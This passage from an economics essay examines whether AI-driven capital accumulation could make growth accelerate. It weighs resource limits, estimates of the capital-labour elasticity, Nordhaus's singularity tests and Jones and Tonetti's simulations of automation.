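Sunlight is the largest of the fixed supplies. According to Trammell and Korinek, it delivers energy to the earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people consume it. They conclude that a hard limit on resources is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future.

At today's growth rates that seems safe. If energy use rose by 2 per cent a year, it would take more than 400 years to match all the sunlight that reaches the ground, but at 20 per cent a year it would take 43 years.

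In the table's economy with no scarce resource, output reaches 5,000 times its starting level around year 90, when it is growing by about 16 per cent a year. If energy use rose in proportion to output, and people were willing to collect only a hundredth of the sunlight, output would reach the energy limit around year 55, when it is growing by about 10 per cent a year. Energy would end the acceleration within a century, but only after growth had become several times faster than any rich country has sustained.

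Metals are less of a problem than they first appear. Trammell and Korinek point out that rare-earth metals, which are widely used in electronics, occur at low concentrations throughout the earth's crust, so an economy with enough energy could keep extracting them. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder writes that iron and aluminium are practically unlimited but copper is harder to supply. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would mean mining about as much copper again as in all of history.

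Binder estimates that an economy ten times today's size would be mining ore with 0.15 per cent copper and would need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Before that point, builders could use aluminium for most wiring. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper cable that carries the same current, but weighs half as much.

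Binder finds fossil fuels a more serious constraint. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. In his calculation for factories staffed around the clock, the economy could grow by 79 per cent a year on fossil fuels if costs did not rise. At the costs he projects for 2030, running everything on solar power and batteries would lower this to 45 per cent, and using nuclear power would lower it to 50 per cent.

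The switch to clean power would lower growth once, but poorer ores would keep lowering it as mining continued. Poorer ores reduce A in the growth formulas, because building each new machine takes more machinery. Growth accelerates only if engineers improve machines faster than ores get worse. Binder's estimates for metals stop at a tenfold expansion, which an economy growing by 50 per cent a year would complete in under six years, so they provide little evidence about the rest of a long boom.

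Shortages of electricity or computer chips are temporary limits, because power stations and chip factories are capital, and the economy can build more of them. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to be slow, which would hold back the boom at first but not cap growth.

### Efficiency and the laws of physics

An economy could avoid a resource limit by using less of the resource for each unit of output. Nordhaus suggests this in reply to the objection that accelerating growth would violate the laws of physics. He accepts that every process needs some energy, but argues that the energy needed per unit of output can in theory fall as fast as output rises.

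Nordhaus concludes that smaller devices and better use of materials can overcome physical limits on accelerating growth, though he says the issues are too deep for his paper to treat adequately. His example is computing. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, drew about 150 kilowatts. A desktop computer now draws about 75 watts and does vastly more computation, so the energy per operation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion.

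Computing is a favourable example because a calculation has no fixed physical size. By contrast, a tonne of steel must contain a tonne of material. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours by Binder's figure, and better software could not cut that by a factor of a trillion. Carnot's theorem, a result in thermodynamics, limits the fraction of heat that any engine can turn into work. A power station that already converts 40 per cent of its heat into electricity could never improve by more than a factor of 2.5.

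Aghion and colleagues model this difference by giving each task its own productivity. Suppose a superintelligent AI makes some tasks infinitely productive, but natural laws limit the rest. If tasks are complements, output then depends on the tasks that are still hard to improve. Machines could still do those tasks, which would leave an AK economy, but growth would accelerate only while those tasks kept getting more productive.

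This limit caps A even if land and energy are plentiful. The earlier formula for infinitely productive tasks gives the size of the cap. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and the tasks AI can improve without limit account for half of costs, A can at most double. In the AK example, A would rise from one third to two thirds, and growth would level off at about 12 per cent a year. If those tasks accounted for nine tenths of costs, A could rise tenfold and growth could reach 78 per cent a year.

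Hanson (1998) argues in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the short-term effect on the economy would be minor, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. Cheaper generation would help much more if firms also found new ways to organise production and transport around it, but that takes time. The possible bottlenecks he lists include land, raw materials, energy, places to dispose of waste and regulatory approval, and better machines might do little to speed up approval.

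## Does the economic record show growth being driven by capital?

Better machines have driven much of past growth, but as of the early 2020s they had not made it accelerate. In the capital-only models, growth accelerates if σ is above one, meaning that machines replace workers easily, and if A keeps rising. Most estimates put σ near one half, and the accompanying estimates of A show it falling. American productivity growth slowed after 2004, and computers earn a smaller share of income than they did in 2000. But these figures describe machines that mostly needed people to work with them, so they are weak evidence about an AI that could do a person's whole job.

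### Estimates of σ

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies. The average is 0.9, close to one, the value at which capital and labour keep constant shares of income. To find out why the estimates differ, they recorded 71 features of how researchers produced each one.

They trace the high average to three problems. Some studies compare countries instead of following one economy over time. Some ignore the condition that firms keep adding machines until the last one earns only what it costs. There is also publication bias: less precise studies tend to report larger elasticities, as would happen if researchers discarded noisy estimates near zero and kept equally noisy ones that were too high. After correcting for all three problems, they get an average of 0.3.

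*Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) reports that correcting for publication bias alone gives an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of about 0.5. It also cites a survey by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, which covers 2,419 estimates from American studies and finds plausible values between 0.45 and 0.87.

All of these values are below one, but they vary widely. Capital earned 42 per cent of income in American private business in 2023. With that share, the earlier formula for the ceiling on output implies that infinitely productive machines would raise output 1.6-fold if σ were 0.45 and 38-fold if it were 0.87.

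### The same data with σ above one

Nobody can directly observe σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. By Young's figures for American private industry from 1987 to 2021, capital per unit of labour grew by 1.7 per cent a year, and wages grew by 0.9 per cent a year relative to the cost of using a machine. If technology had favoured neither input, σ would be 1.7/0.9, or about 1.9, so machines and workers would be gross substitutes. But σ could also be below one if labour-augmenting technology (B) was improving faster than capital-augmenting technology (A). As Young notes, Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez showed in 1978 that data of this kind cannot separate the two explanations without a further assumption.

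With the CES formula, each possible σ implies a different history of technology:

growth of B − growth of A = (growth of K/L − σ × growth of relative wages) / (1 − σ).

The other piece of information is overall productivity growth, the part of output growth that more machines and more work do not explain. It equals the growth rate of A weighted by capital's share of income, plus the growth rate of B weighted by labour's share. It averaged 0.58 per cent a year over the period.

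The table applies both formulas to Young's averages. The last column assumes that A keeps growing at the rate shown, and takes the saving rate (25 per cent), depreciation (5 per cent) and Y/K (one third) from the earlier examples. The results are illustrative and are not Young's own.

| Assumed σ | Growth of A, per cent a year | Growth of B, per cent a year | Years until capital could sustain growth alone |
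|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.4 | never |
| 0.5 | −0.9 | 1.6 | never |
| 1.25 | 1.9 | −0.4 | about 200 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | about 240 |

In the two lower rows, the economy is of a kind that can accelerate. But machines improved so slowly that, at that pace, it would take more than two centuries before capital could sustain growth without more workers.

Young finds the upper rows more believable. σ would have to exceed 1.38 for neither A nor B to have fallen between 1987 and 2021, and 1.72 for neither to have fallen after 2004. Few published estimates are that high. He also considers whether statisticians have undercounted growth, for example in services. If σ is 0.5 and neither A nor B fell, overall productivity must have grown by 1.2 per cent a year from 2004 to 2021, almost four times the official figure. He calls errors of that size implausible.

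His own estimates come from 61 industries. To identify σ, he assumes that unexpected changes in the productivity of capital, labour and purchased materials are unrelated to one another. He compares 12 versions of his model, which differ in how they group the inputs and in whether they constrain each elasticity to be above or below one. The two that fit best put σ at 0.43 and 0.47, with A falling by 1.0 and 1.3 per cent a year. Two others, which fit less well, constrain σ to be above one and put it at about 1.5, with A rising by a little over 1 per cent a year.

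Young calls his assumption heroic and says that believing the exact estimates requires "restrictive articles of faith". The case for a σ below one therefore rests on the agreement of many imperfect methods. A can fall even if machines do not get worse, because automation spreads capital over more tasks.

### What computers show

Computers are the closest thing to AI in the historical data. Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. The share fell even though firms own far more computing power than they did in 2000, as we would expect if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computers and other inputs were below one. If σ were above one, falling prices would have led firms to buy so many more computers that their share of income rose.

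But the fall is small compared with the growth in computing power. The ratio of computers' income to all other income has dropped by about 31 per cent. If computing power had grown tenfold relative to other inputs in that time, σ would be 0.86, using the last section's formula linking the resource share to σ. If it had grown a thousandfold, σ would be 0.95. Unlimited computing would then raise output by about 20 per cent in the first case and 75 per cent in the second, compared with 1 per cent if σ were 0.3.

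Firms used the extra computers partly for work that people or older machines had done before. If the set of tasks had stayed fixed, computers' share of income would have fallen further, and this rough estimate of σ would be lower. Jones and Tonetti make the same distinction for capital and labour, where σ is higher when firms can automate new tasks than when they cannot. They treat estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks, which they set at 0.3.

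### Would the old σ hold for AI?

Estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, measure how firms responded to changes in wages and prices, given the machines available at the time. A haulage firm facing higher wages could buy larger lorries, but it could not buy lorries that drove themselves. If AI can do the driving, the firm's past response is a poor guide to how it would respond now. In Korinek and Suh's model, σ can jump from below one to infinity as automation spreads.

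Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". In a related objection to them, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that once the weak links are no longer human, the elasticity stops mattering for the value of human labour, and energy and similar inputs would limit growth. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) suggests adding digital workers, much like Edhan and Hellman's artificial labour, to the growth models. This would remove the main limit on growth in those models, which is how slowly people improve.

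Both arguments hold only if AI does whole jobs, and AI that does only part of a job can have the opposite effect. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only one of their tasks. Jones expects the reverse for Uber drivers, whose work AI could take over completely. He also points out that development of self-driving cars has gone on for more than 20 years since the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for them in 2005.

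So the past estimates probably describe AI well as long as people still have to do some essential tasks, but they do not show how long that will be.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus tested whether the economy was approaching the singularity in his model. His working paper concluded that, by these tests, the singularity was not near. He published the final version in 2021. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, he found no singularity before 2100.

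Before a singularity, productivity growth should accelerate and capital's share of income should head towards 100 per cent. Nordhaus found that productivity growth was slowing. According to a comment under the same post, two of seven tests imply a singularity more than 100 years away, and the economy fails the other five. The tests use data from before 2021, so they describe the economy before the current generation of AI.

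The table compares four signs of capital-driven acceleration with more recent American figures. Productivity growth and the capital share are the two tests just described. The other two signs follow from Nordhaus's model, in which people accumulate capital faster and faster and information capital takes a growing share of income. The first two rows use Young's data, and the last two use Jones and Tonetti's.

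| Measure | What should happen before an acceleration | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall productivity growth, per cent a year | It rises | 0.84 (1987–2004) | 0.32 (2004–2021) |
| Growth of capital per unit of labour, per cent a year | It rises | 2.2 (1987–2004) | 1.3 (2004–2021) |
| Capital's share of income | It approaches 100% | 33% (2000) | 42% (2023) |
| Computers' share of income | It rises | 4.3% (about 2000) | 3.0% (latest) |

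Capital's share of income is the only measure that has moved in the direction an acceleration requires. It was 35 per cent in 1950 and 33 per cent in both 1975 and 2000, then rose by nine percentage points over the next 23 years. At that rate, it would reach 100 per cent around 2170.

The rise in capital's share also has other explanations. When σ is below one, it goes up if automation spreads faster than machines improve, as in the task-based models, and growth need not accelerate. Jones and Tonetti assume markets are competitive. If firms gained more power to raise prices, their extra profits would count as income from capital even if machines had replaced no workers.

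The productivity slowdown is ambiguous too, because a new technology can spread for a long time before output responds much. Jones says that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Slow growth in the 2010s is therefore only weak evidence about growth in the 2030s.

Rising productivity would not quickly settle the question either. In the earlier simulation with σ at 1.25, output growth rose by only 1.3 percentage points in the first decade. Most forecasts of AI's effect are smaller than that. Jones and Tonetti cite Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, and Aghion and Bunel, who expect it to add 0.7.

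In some models, growth starts to accelerate in the industries that make machines, while σ for the whole economy is still below one. Trammell and Korinek see little sign that an explosion led by capital goods has begun, and the slower growth of capital per unit of labour up to 2021 is consistent with that. Computing is the most likely exception. AI chip capacity has been growing fast (see the section on research), but spending on information-processing equipment is still a small part of American GDP.

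Even a large rise in AI investment would be hard to interpret. Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not the centre later produces anything valuable. Investment shows that firms expect AI to be profitable, but a capital-driven acceleration would also require the new machines to raise output enough to pay for still more machines.

### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti study how machines improved at the level of individual tasks. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they divide overall productivity growth into two parts:

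productivity growth = baseline + capital's share × gap.

The baseline is how fast people improve at their tasks, plus any neutral productivity growth. The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year, the baseline was −0.1 per cent and capital's average share was 0.35, which makes the gap 3.6 percentage points.

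The baseline is hard to measure because some of B's growth of 2.3 per cent a year came from automation. To remove this effect, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast automation had spread, but there are no official statistics on that. They asked OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool based on a large language model, to list tasks that each sector had always needed and judge how far each was automated at different dates.

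By this measure, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. About 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks were automated each year. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, this automation adds 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 per cent a year, to the growth of B, which is slightly more than the observed increase.

So people have hardly improved at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti give the example of a graduate today who, without a computer, would probably be little better at writing an essay or inverting a matrix than a graduate in 1950. The official figures already remove the effects of longer schooling, so this result does not mean that education is worthless.

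The calculation also assumes that the tasks firms automate are at least as expensive in labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard is often easy for machines. If the assumption holds, the gap is a lower limit.

Replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. In this sense, better capital has driven most growth in American productivity for 70 years. Growth has stayed steady because people still do the remaining tasks and get better at them slowly.

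### If automation had stopped in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving as fast as they did. This is the historical version of a capital-only model in which A rises but machines do not take over new work.

Productivity growth in private business would have been at least 87 per cent lower, at about 0.2 per cent a year. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42 per cent. The table gives the results by sector.

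| Sector | Automation frozen from | Gap between machines and people, points a year | Productivity growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 3.8 | 50% |
| Computers | 1987 | 9.5 | 20% |

The loss is larger in private business than in most of the separate sectors, mainly because automation stops 37 years earlier there and the losses accumulate for longer. The computer industry has the smallest proportional loss because its baseline grew by up to 9 per cent a year, which means that much of its progress did not depend on new automation.

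These figures are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. With σ at 0.1, the loss in private business falls to 57 per cent. With σ at 0.5 it rises to 134 per cent, which means productivity would have declined. Halving the language model's estimate of how fast automation spread cuts the gap in private business from 3.6 points to 0.1, which removes most of the case that machines improved faster than people. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key weak link in their results.

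The estimates have also changed with each version. In the January version, the estimated gap was at least 5 points, and freezing automation would have removed essentially all productivity growth. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their February webinar, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

Young divides productivity growth differently. He statistically separates the trade-off between A and B, which he attributes to automation, from improvements that raise productivity without such a trade-off. In his best-fitting model, the trade-off accounts for a sixth, or at most a third, of productivity growth, but in the second-best model it can account for all of that growth. Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. When a machine takes over a task and then improves for 30 years, Jones and Tonetti credit the later improvement to automation,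 while Young's method may count it as ordinary technical progress.

The size of automation's contribution therefore remains uncertain, but the record gives little support to the idea that improving existing machines is enough.

### Simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti use the same accounting to simulate the future. Their model automates research as well as production, so it does not test capital alone. Research uses a share of output, so automation speeds up discovery, and new ideas improve machines and lead to further automation.

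One set of simulations extends the historical trends of private business, and growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. The other set assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. In these simulations, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

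These numbers have also changed with each version. The table compares the January draft, the March draft and the slides from Jones's May talk, where the faster scenario is called "Moore's Law Everywhere".

| Version in 2026 | Extra income by 2040 if AI continues the past | Extra income by 2060 if AI continues the past | Growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | 19% | not included |
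| March | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| May | 4% | 15% | 13% |

Extra income here means income above what steady growth at today's rate would bring. The revisions make little difference in the scenario where past trends continue.

In the March draft, each scenario has three versions: machines eventually do every task, machines approach that point without reaching it, or 3 per cent of tasks always need people. When machines do everything, growth explodes. When 3 per cent of tasks remain, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If AI continues past trends, income looks the same in all three versions for 75 years, so an economist in 2060 could not use income data to tell which one the economy was following.

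Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback from ideas to automation to output and back to ideas. Jones and Tonetti call this strength Φ (phi, unrelated to the φ in the data model). If Φ is above one, growth explodes, and if it is below one, growth settles at a constant rate. They give an approximate formula:

Φ = (rate at which people improve + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / initial growth of output.

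Φ is about one if σ is 0.3, people improve by 0.5 per cent a year, 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks are automated each year, and output grows by 3 per cent a year, including population growth. The full calculation gives a Φ of 0.95 and long-run growth of 19 per cent a year, though the economy approaches that rate very slowly. If 4 per cent of the remaining tasks are automated each year, as in the computer industry, Φ is about two.

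The history of private business therefore puts the economy almost exactly at the boundary for explosive growth. If σ were 0.5 in the approximate formula, Φ would be about 1.3 and growth would eventually explode. The data cannot show which side of the boundary it is on. The finding that growth would accelerate slowly is firmer, since even with Φ at two the explosion takes about 40 years.

### Are the simulations too slow?

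The main criticism is that the simulations base the speed of automation on a period when AI did very little. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, against 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. The data end between 2017 and 2023, and Bayesian Investor argues that AI began to learn general skills about a decade ago but has not yet grown enough to show up in them. He cites the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the research organisation METR, and predicts robots as capable as a typical human worker around the end of this decade.

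The disagreement is mainly about the rate of automation. Bayesian Investor thinks that Jones and Tonetti's model would give the faster forecast if it used the faster rate. The historical rate has been stable. The shares of tasks automated imply that firms automated 1.6 per cent of the remaining tasks a year from 1950 to 1975, 1.9 per cent from 1975 to 2000 and 1.7 per cent from 2000 to 2023. In software, however, the rate has risen substantially.

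For machines to do 99 per cent of tasks by 2030, up from 81 per cent in 2023, firms would have to automate about 40 per cent of the remaining tasks every year. That is more than 20 times the historical rate and about ten times the rate in the computer industry. The economic record contains nothing similar, but it also contains no machine that could learn most jobs, so it does not rule out automation that fast.

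Coey was responding to the January draft, which had no faster scenario, and he criticized the structure of the model. The model assumes that each new idea improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, but companies would have strong reasons to direct research at the tasks that hold output back. The model also has only one stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that specifically improves AI. And AI might change how research works, for example by helping scientists combine earlier discoveries, in which case past estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find would not apply.

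The faster scenario partly addresses this by assuming that machines everywhere improve as computers have, in which case growth accelerates within decades. It still assumes a single stock of ideas, the same difficulty of finding new ones, and an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. Coey's point about AI improving AI concerns research, so it does not make acceleration from capital alone more likely.

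His point about directing research at bottlenecks applies to capital-only AI, because human researchers could do the directing. But high wages have always rewarded inventors for automating expensive work, and that incentive produced the steady rate of automation in the data. To speed up automation, AI would have to make the remaining tasks both easier and more profitable to automate.
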